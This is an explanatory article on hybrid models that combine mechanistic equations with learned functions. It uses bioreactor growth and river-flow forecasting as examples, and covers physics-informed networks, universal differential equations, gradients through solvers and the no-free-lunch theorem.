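# Hybrid mechanistic and data-driven models: prior knowledge, data, interpretability and generalisation

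## What is a hybrid model, and what is inductive bias?

A hybrid model is a mathematical model that combines equations describing how a system works with a function learned from data, which covers what the equations leave out. People build hybrid models for systems they only partly understand. For example, a chemical engineer knows without measuring anything that mass is conserved in a sealed tank, but may be unable to derive how fast a particular reaction in the tank will run. Researchers in hydrology, weather forecasting, molecular simulation and biology also know some of the governing laws but lack some of the details.

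The equations alone would be a mechanistic model, which states how the parts of a system affect one another and has few free parameters. A learned function alone would be a data-driven model, which is flexible and gets its form mainly from fitting data. Hybrids are also called grey-box models (between the "white box" of theory and the "black box" of curve-fitting) or semi-parametric models. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the bioreactor as the canonical example, which is simple enough to write out in full.

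### A bioreactor modelled three ways

A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells feed on a nutrient, such as sugar, and multiply, often to make a drug. Engineers want to predict how many cells the tank will hold after a given number of hours, because finding out by experiment is slow. Hur, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* that a run takes days to weeks and that companies treat the results as trade secrets.

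Take the mechanistic model first. Let X be the concentration of cells and S the concentration of sugar. Fonseca, Laubenbacher and Böttcher (2026), in *Learning dynamical systems with biochemically informed neural ordinary differential equations*, use this pair of equations:

dX/dt = μ(S)·X − k·X

dS/dt = −μ(S)·X / Y

Cells increase through growth, at a rate μ that depends on the sugar, and decrease through decay, at a constant rate k. Sugar disappears in proportion to growth, and the yield Y says how much cell mass a unit of sugar produces. These are mass balances, a kind of bookkeeping. They leave open how μ depends on S, and for that modellers usually borrow a formula named after the French biochemist Jacques Monod:

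μ(S) = μmax·S / (K + S)

The growth rate rises with sugar and levels off at μmax, and K is the sugar concentration at which it reaches half of μmax. Fonseca and colleagues set μmax to 0.86 per hour and K to 0.0138 kilograms per cubic metre. At 0.1 kilograms of sugar per cubic metre, the cells then grow at about 0.76 per hour, and more sugar can raise that by only about 0.1. Four numbers (μmax, K, Y and k) determine everything the model predicts from a given start. The Monod formula is empirical. It describes the growth of many microbes but does not follow from a deeper law. Even a "mechanistic" model usually includes some curve-fitting, so the difference between the two kinds of model is one of degree.

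A purely data-driven model leaves out the mechanistic equations. One of the models that Hur and colleagues tested is a neural network, a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, whose weights a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the data. It predicts the cell density at a given time from the conditions of the run (temperature, acidity, starting nutrient and growth medium). Building it doesn't require knowing a growth law, but nothing in it ties growth to the remaining sugar, so it can predict that cells are still multiplying hours after the sugar has run out. Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues (2023) report that neural networks often break conservation laws in this way in *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling*, a review of thirty years of work on bioreactor hybrids.

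The hybrid keeps both mass balances but replaces μ with a neural network, which can be tiny. *Seed Train Optimization in Microcarrier-Based Cell Culture Post In Situ Cell Detachment*, a study of animal cells that grow on small floating beads, uses a network with a single hidden layer of three nodes. The network estimates the current growth rate from the stirring speed, the density of beads and the initial number of cells, and the equation dX/dt = μX turns that rate into a prediction. If the network is used in the fuller pair of equations above, it may get the growth rate wrong, but the model will still predict the right amount of sugar used per gram of new cells. Some other hybrids use a network to correct the output of a complete mechanistic model.

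### Why a learner needs assumptions

All three models contain assumptions that did not come from measurements in the tank. In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this bias. He meant any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the training examples. It is now usually called inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that favour some predictions over others before there are data to decide between them. The word is not a criticism here, since a learner without any inductive bias could not predict anything new.

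Suppose an engineer can set temperature, acidity and sugar each to low or high, and records only whether the cells grow fast or slowly. There are eight combinations of settings, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules linking settings to growth. The engineer tests four combinations. Sixteen rules fit all four results, but for any untested combination, eight of them predict fast growth and eight predict slow growth, so the data favour neither answer. To predict an untested result, the engineer has to add an assumption, such as that more sugar never slows growth. Then, if the cells grew fast at low sugar, they must also grow fast at high sugar with the same temperature and acidity, and that case needs no experiment. David Hume made the philosophical version of this point in 1739. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* quotes him above its account of the no-free-lunch theorem, which generalises this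 count.

Neural networks also have inductive biases, but these are weaker and harder to state than a hybrid model's. The architecture and training procedure make a network more likely to learn some curves, mostly smooth ones, than others. A hybrid model replaces these vague assumptions with specific ones, which can be wrong in specific ways.

How far the assumptions must narrow the choice of function depends on the model's complexity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. The Monod formula, with two parameters, can only produce curves that rise and level off. *The rise of scientific machine learning* (Noordijk, Garcia Gomez and colleagues, 2024) notes that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, and that this makes networks prone to overfitting. A model overfits when it matches accidents of the training data, such as measurement errors, along with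 the real pattern. For example, a large network trained on twenty noisy readings of cell density can fit a curve through every one of them, with wiggles in between that the next run will not repeat. Statisticians call the balance between too little flexibility and too much the bias–variance trade-off.

A model with too little flexibility can be misspecified, meaning that its equations cannot match the real system at any parameter values. For example, high sugar concentrations slow growth in many organisms, so the true growth rate rises to a peak and then falls, but the Monod curve never falls as sugar increases, whatever the values of μmax and K. More data do not fix this; they only locate the closest fit the equations allow more exactly. A hybrid with a learned growth rate could capture the peak if some of the training runs had enough sugar to show it. But its mass balances can also be misspecified,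 for example if they omit a second nutrient that the cells consume. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, warn that an error in the built-in knowledge biases the whole model and limits how well it can perform.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. Fonseca and colleagues trained their bioreactor model on simulated runs that started with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 kilograms of nutrient per cubic metre. These runs give a network almost no basis for predicting a run that starts with 5. The Monod formula still gives a prediction, which is correct if growth levels off and badly wrong if the extra nutrient slows the cells. Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024) state in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* that predictions from first principles carry over to new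 settings as long as the model's assumptions hold there.

### From grey boxes to scientific machine learning

Engineers started combining neural networks with mass balances in the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, one that receives fresh nutrient during the run. A small network estimated the quantities that nobody could measure or derive, and the mass balances made up the rest of the model. Agharafeie and colleagues report that two standard techniques for estimating the unknowns in a mechanistic model did better than the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model was available, but worse when that model was incomplete or unreliable. The data came from a simulation, which made the test easier because the modeller could be certain that the mass balances held.

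Thompson and Kramer followed in 1994 with a simulated penicillin fermentation. Their network adjusted the output of a Monod-type growth formula instead of replacing the formula, and they described the result as semi-parametric. Schubert and coauthors then applied the idea to a real process, the production of baker's yeast. They added rules to decide when the network's output was reliable, so researchers were already concerned about distribution shift soon after the first hybrid models appeared.

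Agharafeie and colleagues found 185 papers on hybrid models of bioreactors published up to September 2023. The number per year peaked at 15 in 2004, declined until 2015–2016 and has surged since. Most of the papers used small neural networks with one hidden layer. The revival came with deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and much of the new work is called scientific machine learning. Noordijk and colleagues justify combining mechanistic and data-driven models by saying that "the strengths of one are the weaknesses of the other". Better software also helped. To train a network inside a differential equation, Psichogios and Ungar had to set up additional equations that tracked how each weight affected the result. Current machine-learning software calculates those effects automatically. Schweidtmann and colleagues, who come from the older field, complain that other disciplines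 underrate hybrid models or dismiss them as "simply combining some models".

### Rivers as a testing ground

Bioreactor data sets are small and often secret, and much of the best evidence about hybrids comes instead from predicting river flow. These models predict a river's flow from the weather over its basin, the land that drains to one point. Long daily records exist for thousands of basins, and hydrologists have good mechanistic and data-driven models.

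The traditional tool is the conceptual hydrological model, a mechanistic model that treats the basin as a few connected water stores (snow, soil and groundwater). Rain fills the stores, evaporation drains them, and each store releases water at a rate that depends on how full it is. In the simplest case, a store holding an amount of water W obeys dW/dt = rain − evaporation − c·W, where c is a constant that the modeller fits. As in the bioreactor, the balance of inflows and outflows is well established, but the release rule is an educated guess. Modellers have made many such guesses, and one software toolbox that Wouter Knoben and colleagues published in 2019 contains 46 conceptual models. HBV, one of the best-known conceptual models, dates from the 1970s, and hydrologists normally calibrate it separately for each basin.

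Its main data-driven rival is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that processes the weather day by day and carries an internal memory forward. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of the memory to erase, how much to add and how much to use in the prediction. January's snowfall can therefore affect the predicted flow in April without an explicit snow equation. Frederik Kratzert and colleagues applied LSTMs to the problem in 2018, and later added fixed attributes of each basin as inputs so that one model could serve many basins. LSTMs are now usually trained on many basins together, the reverse of the usual practice with HBV, and Kratzert and colleagues have since published an opinion article whose title advises never training an LSTM on a single basin.

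That advice depends on large collections of basins. The standard ones are the CAMELS data sets, which pair daily weather and river flow with descriptions of each basin. The first covered the United States, and many countries have followed. *AIFL* (2026), a paper on a global flow-forecasting model, cites national sets ranging from 222 basins in Australia to 1,582 in Germany. Another collection, Caravan, combines basins from many countries.

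Hydrologists usually score predictions by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − predicted flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean observed flow)²

A perfect model has an NSE of 1, and one that is no better than always predicting the mean flow has an NSE of 0. There is no lower limit. Because the formula squares the errors, a few missed floods can outweigh months of accurate low flows. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) reports a median NSE of −0.378 and a mean of −4.688 across the stations of this southern African basin for an LSTM that received only rainfall data. A version with Caravan's inputs, including fixed basin attributes, reached a median of 0.109 but still scored below zero at 16 stations. A few stations with very low scores can pull the mean far below the median, as happened with the rainfall-only model, which is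 a good reason to look at medians.

LSTMs have set the standard for some years. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) describes them as consistently outperforming mechanistic models in regional comparisons, and *Chronos-2* (2026), which tests a general-purpose forecasting model on the 1,582 German basins, treats an ensemble of LSTMs as the current upper limit for deep learning in hydrology. Their lead may not last, because in November 2026 *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reported a process-based (mechanistic) model that matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents, so hybrids now have strong competitors of both kinds.

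### Three promises

Advocates claim that a hybrid model needs less data than a data-driven one, is easier to interpret, and generalises better to conditions outside its training data. Samadi and Schuppert write that a hybrid "inherits the interpretability, data efficiency, and extrapolation properties of mechanistic models". The claims have hardly changed since 1992, when Psichogios and Ungar wrote that their hybrid extrapolated much more accurately than a standard neural network, was easier to analyse and interpret, and required significantly fewer training examples.

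Schweidtmann and colleagues explain why hybrid models need fewer experiments with a small example that fits the bioreactor well. Suppose an outcome y depends on three factors, say temperature, acidity and sugar, with no effects more complicated than interactions between them. A data-driven model y = f(temperature, acidity, sugar) needs 2³ = 8 experiments, one for each combination of low and high values. If the effect of sugar is known to have the Monod form, then y = S/(S + p) · f(temperature, acidity), and the learned part f depends on only two factors. Four experiments are then enough to fit its four coefficients, provided p is also known. Using the Monod form also lets the model predict at untested sugar levels, as long as that form is right. The split between known and learned parts also makes the model interpretable, because an engineer can plot the learned growth rate against temperature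 and compare the curve with what biologists expect, though whether that counts as understanding the model depends on what one means by "understanding".

Including equations in a model does not guarantee any of this. Hur and colleagues compared nine models on eleven data sets of bacterial growth, scoring them by R², the share of the variation in the growth curves that a model explains. A hybrid built on a full set of growth and nutrient equations averaged 0.521. (A variant with further equations for temperature and acidity averaged 0.554, but they could run it on only seven of the data sets.) A recurrent network without any growth equations came close, at 0.494, while growth equations fitted without a network scored 0.204. Another hybrid, which combined a fixed growth curve with a weak learned correction, scored 0.090, worse than the 0.157 obtained by simply predicting the average of the training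 runs.

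## How is scientific knowledge built into a learned model?

Modellers combine scientific equations with a learned function in six main ways, listed here roughly from loosest to tightest. They can impose soft constraints, which make violations less likely but still possible, by training a network on simulated data, penalising it for breaking an equation, or using it to correct a mechanistic prediction. They can impose hard constraints, which no setting of the network's weights can break, by building a law into the network's structure, using the network to supply an unknown rate inside known equations, or using it to set the parameters of a complete mechanistic model.

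The names of the designs vary between fields, so a model's equations are a safer guide to its design than its label. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) gives "serial" and "parallel" as the usual classification. In a serial hybrid, the network's output goes into the mechanistic equations, while a parallel hybrid adds the network's prediction to the mechanistic model's. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (2024) uses "parallel" for networks that stand in for a mechanistic model, and groups learned corrections and learned parameters under "sequential".

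### Pretraining on simulations

A modeller who trusts the bioreactor equations can use them to manufacture data. The procedure is to draw values for μmax, K, Y and k from the ranges in the literature, solve the equations, record the growth curve and repeat. A network with no equations inside it then trains in two stages:

1. adjust the weights to reduce the error on the simulated curves
2. starting from those weights, reduce the error on the real measurements, in smaller steps

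Machine-learning researchers call the second stage fine-tuning.

Hur and colleagues pretrained a plain network on simulated growth curves and tested it on their eleven data sets of bacterial growth. Its average R² was 0.168 without pretraining and 0.515 with it, almost as good as the 0.521 of the hybrid that contains a full set of growth and nutrient equations. Smooth random curves were no substitute for simulated growth. Simulations from several growth equations, with parameters varying by up to 50% either way, worked better than simulations from one equation with parameters varying by 10%. Mixing simulated and real curves in the same stage of training helped less, with a best R² of about 0.30.

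The test suits the method, because Hur and colleagues had removed every curve that a standard growth equation fitted poorly. The plain network's low average also comes mostly from a few data sets on which it failed badly, so much of the gain comes from avoiding those failures.

Pretraining on simulated data does not guarantee that the final model will follow the simulator's equations. The equations affect only the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and enough real data can erase their influence, which is useful if the simulator is wrong.

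### A penalty for breaking an equation

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, is a network whose training includes a penalty for failing to satisfy a known equation. For the bioreactor, the network takes the time t and returns two estimates, X̂ for the cells and Ŝ for the sugar. Training minimises a loss, a single number that adds up the errors:

L = w₁ · mean (X̂ − X measured)²
 + w₂ · mean (dX̂/dt − μ(Ŝ)·X̂ + k·X̂)²
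 + w₃ · mean (dŜ/dt + μ(Ŝ)·X̂/Y)²

The term with w₁ compares the network's output with the measurements. The terms with w₂ and w₃ contain the two mass balances, rearranged so that they equal zero when the curves satisfy them. Modellers can check the balances at any time, including times without a measurement, so the equations constrain the curves between readings. They usually add another term that ties the curves to the known starting concentrations. The method does not need a differential-equation solver, because the network is a formula in t that software can differentiate directly to get dX̂/dt.

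The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much a violation matters compared with a poor fit, and the science does not determine their values. Suitable values also depend on the units. If the engineer measures time in minutes instead of hours, the two balance terms shrink by a factor of 3,600 and the penalty nearly disappears unless the engineer raises w₂ and w₃ to compensate. Hur and colleagues used a single weight λ, with 1 − λ on the data and λ on the equation, and set it to 0.1. Their equation was also simpler, a logistic curve in which growth slows as the cells approach a ceiling. Adding the penalty raised the plain network's score from 0.168 to 0.503. Rudolph and colleagues describe a network for designing optical devices that worked best when the data had more weight than the penalty, which came from Maxwell's equations. A badly weighted PINN can also fail to train.

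The equation in the penalty can be incomplete. *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics* (2019) applies PINNs to a simulated fed-batch bioreactor with an unknown growth rate. The simulated cells follow the Haldane formula, whose peak the Monod curve cannot match. To learn such a rate, a modeller replaces μ(Ŝ) in the loss with a second network and trains both networks together.

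The penalty applies only during training. Rudolph and colleagues point out that the finished model has the same structure as an ordinary network, and any effect of the equation remains only in its weights. A PINN that satisfied the sugar balance at every time checked can still violate it in a run that starts with ten times more sugar. Samadi and Schuppert object to treating firm physical laws this way, because how well the model satisfies them then depends on the amount of training data, even though mass is conserved however many experiments are run. They reserve the data-dependent part of a model for empirical rules, which more evidence can strengthen or weaken.

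### A learned correction to a mechanistic prediction

In a parallel hybrid, the mechanistic model makes a complete prediction and a network g adds a correction:

X predicted(t) = X mechanistic(t) + g(t, temperature, acidity)

Training is easy. The modeller runs the mechanistic model, subtracts its predictions from the measurements, and fits the network to the differences. The mechanistic model can be old or closed-source software, since the method uses only its output.

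Rudolph and colleagues illustrate the design with simulated readings from a vibration sensor. The signal combines a slow oscillation that follows a known equation with fast local wiggles that do not, and the training data have a gap from time 5 to time 15. The learned part is a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves whose estimate returns to a preset average, here zero, where data are missing. The equation alone misses the wiggles, and the Gaussian process alone predicts roughly zero through the gap. The sum of the two tracks the wiggles where there are data and follows the known oscillation in the gap.

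That graceful behaviour comes from the choice of learner. A neural network's output does not generally return to zero away from its training data, so a network could have added a large, meaningless correction in the gap. Rudolph and colleagues also describe a stricter version that filters slow changes out of the learned part and fast changes out of the mechanistic part, so the correction cannot shift the long-run trend.

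Without such a limit, the parallel design doesn't guarantee physically possible predictions either. The mechanistic prediction obeys the mass balances, but it may not once g is added. If g adds 0.1 kilograms of cells per cubic metre, the model doesn't subtract the sugar needed to grow them, and if g is negative enough, the model predicts a negative cell concentration.

A mechanistic model with a learned correction is not always more accurate than machine learning alone. The oncology review describes how Kielland and colleagues predicted the response of breast cancers to drug combinations. They fitted a mechanistic model of the molecular pathways to cell-line data, then trained several machine-learning models to predict its errors from the activity of more than 700 genes. The combination did about as well as machine learning alone, but it also provided a molecular interpretation of the response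 and a way to find important genes that the mechanistic model had left out.

A variant feeds the mechanistic prediction into the network as an extra input. Daw and colleagues, as summarised by Rudolph and colleagues, gave a network both the weather over a lake and a physics-based simulation of the lake's temperature. They also penalised it for predicting implausible relations between temperature, density and depth, so their model combines two designs. Feeding in the prediction constrains the model less than adding it to the network's output, because the network can learn to ignore the simulation.

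### Laws built into the network

A modeller can also choose a structure that makes it impossible for the network to break a particular law. Suppose a river model has to divide a day's rain among evaporation, runoff and storage. If a network predicts three amounts freely, they need not add up to the rain that fell. If it produces three scores and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any scores into positive shares that add up to one, the books always balance:

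evaporation = a₁·rain, runoff = a₂·rain, storage = a₃·rain, with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

The network still has to learn from the training data how to divide the rain, because it could assign all of it to evaporation during a flood and still conserve mass.

Energy needs a different construction. A Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus and colleagues applied to a pendulum among other systems, does not predict motion directly. It learns a single function H of the position q and the momentum p, which plays the role of the energy. The laws of classical mechanics then give the motion:

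dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

By the chain rule, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q), which is zero whatever the network's weights are. H therefore stays constant by construction, but the network has to learn from data to make H resemble the pendulum's real energy. This structure is wrong for a pendulum with friction, which loses energy.

Equivariance is the property that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. If f predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule from their positions x, and R is a rotation, then physics requires

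f(R·x) = R·f(x)

Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces on its atoms and change nothing else. One way to ensure this is to have the network compute the molecule's energy from the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change, and then calculate the forces from how that energy changes as the atoms move. A softer approach is to train an ordinary network on many rotated copies of each molecule, but the network then learns this symmetry only approximately.

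*Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) compares hard and soft constraints that encode the same knowledge. A neural ODE is a differential equation whose right-hand side is entirely a network, dx/dt = f(x). A modeller who doesn't know the equation may still know one of the system's equilibria, a state x* where f(x*) must be zero. The output of a standard network is a matrix W times the values h(x) of its last hidden layer, so the condition becomes W·h(x*) = 0. This is a linear equation for W, and training can search among its solutions. Networks constrained this way can still approximate any continuous f that has the right equilibria.

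The experiment used a model of two competing species. With the smallest data set, all versions performed alike. With more data, the network with the equilibria built in as an exact constraint had the lowest error over the whole range of population sizes. Supplying the equilibria as a penalty or as extra data points helped only near the equilibria, and a large penalty weight made the model worse elsewhere. The result comes from one simulated system in which the equilibria were exactly right, so it provides little evidence about using knowledge that is only approximately true.

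### A learned rate inside known equations

Written out, with μ_net for the network, the serial bioreactor hybrid is:

dX/dt = μ_net(S, temperature, acidity)·X − k·X

dS/dt = −μ_net(S, temperature, acidity)·X / Y

To see what this guarantees, multiply the sugar equation by Y and add it to the cell equation. The network cancels out, leaving

d(X + Y·S)/dt = −k·X

The mass of cells plus the mass of cells that the remaining sugar could still produce can therefore never increase, whatever the network's weights are. With a yield of 0.5 and a starting concentration of 0.5 kilograms of sugar per cubic metre, the cells can gain at most 0.25 kilograms per cubic metre, provided the sugar never goes below zero. Multiplying the network's output by the sugar concentration, S, ensures that it doesn't, because growth then stops when the sugar runs out.

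The growth rate can take any shape. It can rise and then fall as sugar increases, as in the Haldane formula, or change with temperature in ways that no existing formula describes. A modeller can narrow the options by making the network adjust an approximate formula, for example μ = μ_Monod(S)·φ, where φ is the network's output. *Partial observations and conservation laws* (2019) uses both approaches for a simulated bioreactor in which light controls the cells' production of enzymes. One version learns each rate from scratch, while the other multiplies the network's output by simplified rate laws with inaccurate parameters and missing terms. *Applications of Machine Learning in Biopharmaceutical Process Development and Manufacturing* (2023) reports a similar serial hybrid of a real process, in which a network estimated how fast cultured cells take up nutrients. The hybrid predicted nutrients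 and product more accurately than standard statistical methods.

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, gave the general form a name. A universal differential equation is one in which a flexible learned function supplies some or all of the terms. The most common version is a sum:

dx/dt = f_known(x, θ) + f_learned(x)

Here x is the state of the system (for the bioreactor, X and S together) and θ stands for the ordinary parameters. As in a parallel hybrid, the network adds a correction, but it corrects the rate of change instead of the final prediction. Its effects therefore build up over time and pass through the rest of the equations.

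Their introductory example is a population of prey x and predators y. They assume that a scientist knows how fast the prey breed and that predators die off at a constant rate, but not how the two species affect each other:

dx/dt = α·x + U₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −θ₁·y + U₂(x, y)

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that reproduces a function. When applied to the networks U₁ and U₂ after they were trained on simulated populations, it recovered the correct interaction terms, which are proportional to x·y. It failed when applied to the data without the known terms.

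A learned term in a universal differential equation can also break the laws that the known terms obey. The serial bioreactor model avoids this because its network supplies only one number, and the fixed yield Y determines how that number enters both the cell equation and the sugar equation. If a modeller instead adds a separate correction to each equation, the model can make cells from nothing. van Aalst, Nies and colleagues (2025) write networks of chemical reactions in *MxlPy*, a software package for biologists, as dS/dt = N·v, where S now lists the concentrations of all the substances, v lists the reaction rates and the matrix N records how much of each substance a reaction makes or uses up. A learned rate inside v keeps the proportions set by N, but the package also lets users add a network after N·v, which can bypass them.

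### How gradients pass through a solver

Training a serial hybrid is harder than fitting a correction, because nobody measures the growth rate directly. The measurements are cell densities, which the network's weights affect only through the solution of the differential equations. Improving the weights requires the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. One shortcut is to fit a smooth curve to the measurements and train the network on its slopes. Rackauckas and colleagues note that this requires closely spaced data. With twenty noisy readings, the slopes would be mostly noise.

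The alternative is to differentiate the solver itself. A solver advances in small steps, each of which is ordinary arithmetic. Take cells that grow at an unknown constant rate r, with no decay and steps of one hour:

X₁ = X₀ + r·X₀ and X₂ = X₁ + r·X₁

If X₀ is 1 and the current guess for r is 0.5, the solver returns X₁ = 1.5 and X₂ = 2.25. Suppose the measured value after two hours is 2.5 and the loss is ½·(X₂ − 2.5)². The gradient comes from working backwards:

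- The loss changes with X₂ at a rate of 2.25 − 2.5 = −0.25.
- In the last step r multiplies X₁, so that step contributes −0.25 × 1.5 = −0.375.
- X₁ affects X₂ by a factor of 1 + r = 1.5, so the loss changes with X₁ at a rate of −0.25 × 1.5 = −0.375.
- In the earlier step r multiplies X₀, so that step contributes −0.375 × 1 = −0.375.

The total is negative (−0.75), so a higher growth rate r would reduce the error. The software raises r a little and solves the equations again. If a neural network supplies the rate, the software continues the calculation at each step, from the rate back to the network's weights. This is backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, with the solver's steps acting as extra layers. The networks in NeuralGCM, a hybrid model of weather and climate, are trained through an atmospheric solver in this way.

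It is also possible to work forwards. If s is the sensitivity of the state x to the weights w, and f is the right-hand side of the differential equation, then s obeys an equation of its own:

ds/dt = (∂f/∂x)·s + ∂f/∂w

Psichogios and Ungar trained the first bioreactor hybrid with additional equations of this kind. The method needs one for each combination of state variable and weight, so two state variables and 1,000 weights require 2,000 extra equations. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024) review these methods in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* and report that computation grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of weights when working forwards, but with their sum when working backwards.

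Working backwards takes extra memory because the calculation needs the state at every step (X₁ and X₀ in the example). One way to save memory is to store only the final state and recover the earlier ones by solving the equations in reverse. This can fail badly because a quantity that dies away quickly in forward time grows explosively in reverse, along with any rounding error in it. Rackauckas and colleagues report that the reversed method in the popular software package torchdiffeq broke down on six of their eight test problems. They develop a rival package, but the underlying instability is well known. A common compromise is to store the state at a few checkpoints and recompute the states between them.

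Sometimes the modeller cannot differentiate the solver's steps because the solver is closed software. *Comparison of neural closure models for discretised PDEs* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to derive a second differential equation, the adjoint equation, that carries the sensitivities backwards in time, and solve it numerically. The resulting gradient is for the exact equations, not the solver's approximation to them, so it can differ slightly from the gradient of the solver's output.

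*A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025) avoids solving the equations repeatedly during training. It treats the concentrations at every time step as unknowns, alongside the network's weights, and an optimiser adjusts all of them together until they satisfy the equations and fit the data. In one example, a hybrid model of a fed-batch bioreactor was trained on only two runs. It fitted the data well but was unlikely to generalise from so few runs. Adjusting the network's output when necessary could keep predictions on new runs within bounds, for example by preventing negative concentrations.

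### A network that sets the parameters

The tightest design keeps every equation, including the formula for growth, and lets a network choose the constants:

dX/dt = μmax·S/(K + S)·X − k·X, with (μmax, K, Y, k) = network(temperature, acidity, medium)

The sugar balance uses the same constants, so the mechanistic model could have made every prediction with some choice of parameters. A modeller can also confine each parameter to a plausible range, such as by preventing the decay rate from being negative. The network adds a rule for choosing the parameters of a new run before anyone has measured it. It cannot correct a wrong formula, such as a Monod curve for cells that grow more slowly when sugar is high.

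Hydrologists apply this design to rivers and call it differentiable parameter learning. In the simplest water store, a network can estimate the release constant c from the basin's soil, slope and vegetation. The modeller trains one network on all the basins together, with gradients passing through the water-balance equations, instead of calibrating c separately for each basin.

Modellers can also fit the network and the mechanistic model separately. The oncology review cites Perez-Aliacar and colleagues, who used microscope images to predict the parameters of a mechanistic model of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Separate fitting is simpler, but an error in an estimated parameter passes straight into the forecast, and the network's training doesn't account for which errors affect the forecast most.

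Some parameters change during a run, for example when cells adapt to their surroundings or people change their behaviour during an epidemic. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) recommend using a neural network to vary the parameter over time if the modeller expects such a change but has no law for it. They use a single equation to represent this design, as well as universal differential equations, neural ODEs and plain mechanistic models. Three on/off switches set whether the equation includes a mechanistic part, a time-varying parameter and a learned term.

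### How free is the learned part?

A time-varying parameter can turn the tightest design into one of the loosest. Suppose the network may set μmax to any value at any moment. Pick almost any smooth curve for the cells, and choose

μmax(t) = (K + S)/S · ((dX/dt)/X + k)

The cell equation then holds exactly. The Monod formula remains but no longer rules out any growth curve, because the network can cancel its effect. The only remaining restriction is that the sugar must not run out. If μmax may depend only on temperature and the temperature is constant, μmax has a single value for the whole run, and the same equations rule out most curves.

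The general form dx/dt = f_known + f_learned has the same weakness. If the true rate of change is F(x), an unconstrained network can learn F − f_known however wrong f_known is. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, warns that an unconstrained learned term may absorb several modelling errors at once, which makes it hard to interpret.

Conversely, a tight limit can make a loose design strict. Hur and colleagues multiplied their learned corrections by a factor ε of 0.01 or 0.1. If the network's output stays between −1 and 1, a correction with ε = 0.01 can move a parallel prediction by at most 0.01, so the hybrid is a mechanistic model in all but name. Every design has a setting of this kind:

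| Design | Tighter when | Looser when |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on simulations | fine-tuning is brief | fine-tuning is long and uses many real data |
| Penalty (PINN) | the equation has a large weight | the equation has a small weight |
| Parallel correction | the correction has a low cap | the correction has no cap |
| Built-in law | the law fixes most of the behaviour | the law fixes only a total |
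| Serial rate | the rate depends on sugar alone | the rate can also vary freely with time |
| Learned parameters | each run has constant parameters | parameters can change at every step |

The size of the network matters as well. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto trained two neural ODEs, one with 1,362 adjustable weights and one with 32, on the same simulated oscillator. Neither included any known equations. From a new starting point, the large network's errors were about 12% and 14% in the two variables, and the small network's were about 4%. The training methods also differed, so size may not explain the whole difference.

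Building scientific knowledge more tightly into a model does not always make it more accurate. Hur and colleagues rank their models by how strongly each relies on growth equations and conclude that accuracy rises steadily with that reliance, but their scores don't quite fit this pattern. The PINN scored 0.503, while a hybrid they rank as more reliant on growth equations, with one inside the solver and a small learned correction, scored only 0.342. Both used simple growth equations that leave out the nutrient. The PINN probably did better because it could depart from its equation wherever the data didn't fit, whereas the hybrid could do so only through a correction that ε kept small.

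## In theory, how much data can prior knowledge replace?

Prior knowledge that is roughly right can replace a great deal of data, but it helps less as measurements accumulate. For linear regression, a short formula gives the amount of data it replaces. Theorists have also worked out how much data a symmetry, a differential equation or a known division into parts can replace, under stricter assumptions. All of these results depend on the knowledge being true, or nearly true, of the system.

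### No free lunch

In the bioreactor with eight combinations of settings, four test results left 16 possible rules, all of which fit the data equally well. David Wolpert proved a general version of this result in 1996, the no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen cases.

Suppose the engineer tested the four combinations with low sugar, and the cells grew fast in two of them. A learner that assumes more sugar never slows growth predicts that the cells will also grow fast in those two combinations when sugar is high, and it has to guess the other two untested cases. Four of the 16 rules that fit these results satisfy its assumption, and it gets an average of 3 of the 4 untested cases right over those rules. It averages only about 1.7 over the other 12 rules, and exactly 2 over all 16, which is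 no better than tossing a coin.

Despite the theorem, some learners can be better than others in practice, because real systems are not drawn at random from all possible rules. If they were, testing two models on held-out data would not help to choose between them, and picking the one that did worse would work just as well. Some researchers conclude that the theorem has little relevance to machine learning. But it does show that an assumption can help only by matching the system, so calculating the assumption's value requires first supposing something about how the system behaves.

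### The cost of a parameter

Suppose an engineer takes n measurements at fixed settings. Each measurement is the true value plus independent random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The model is a sum of p known functions of the settings, each multiplied by an adjustable parameter. Least squares chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and the measurements.

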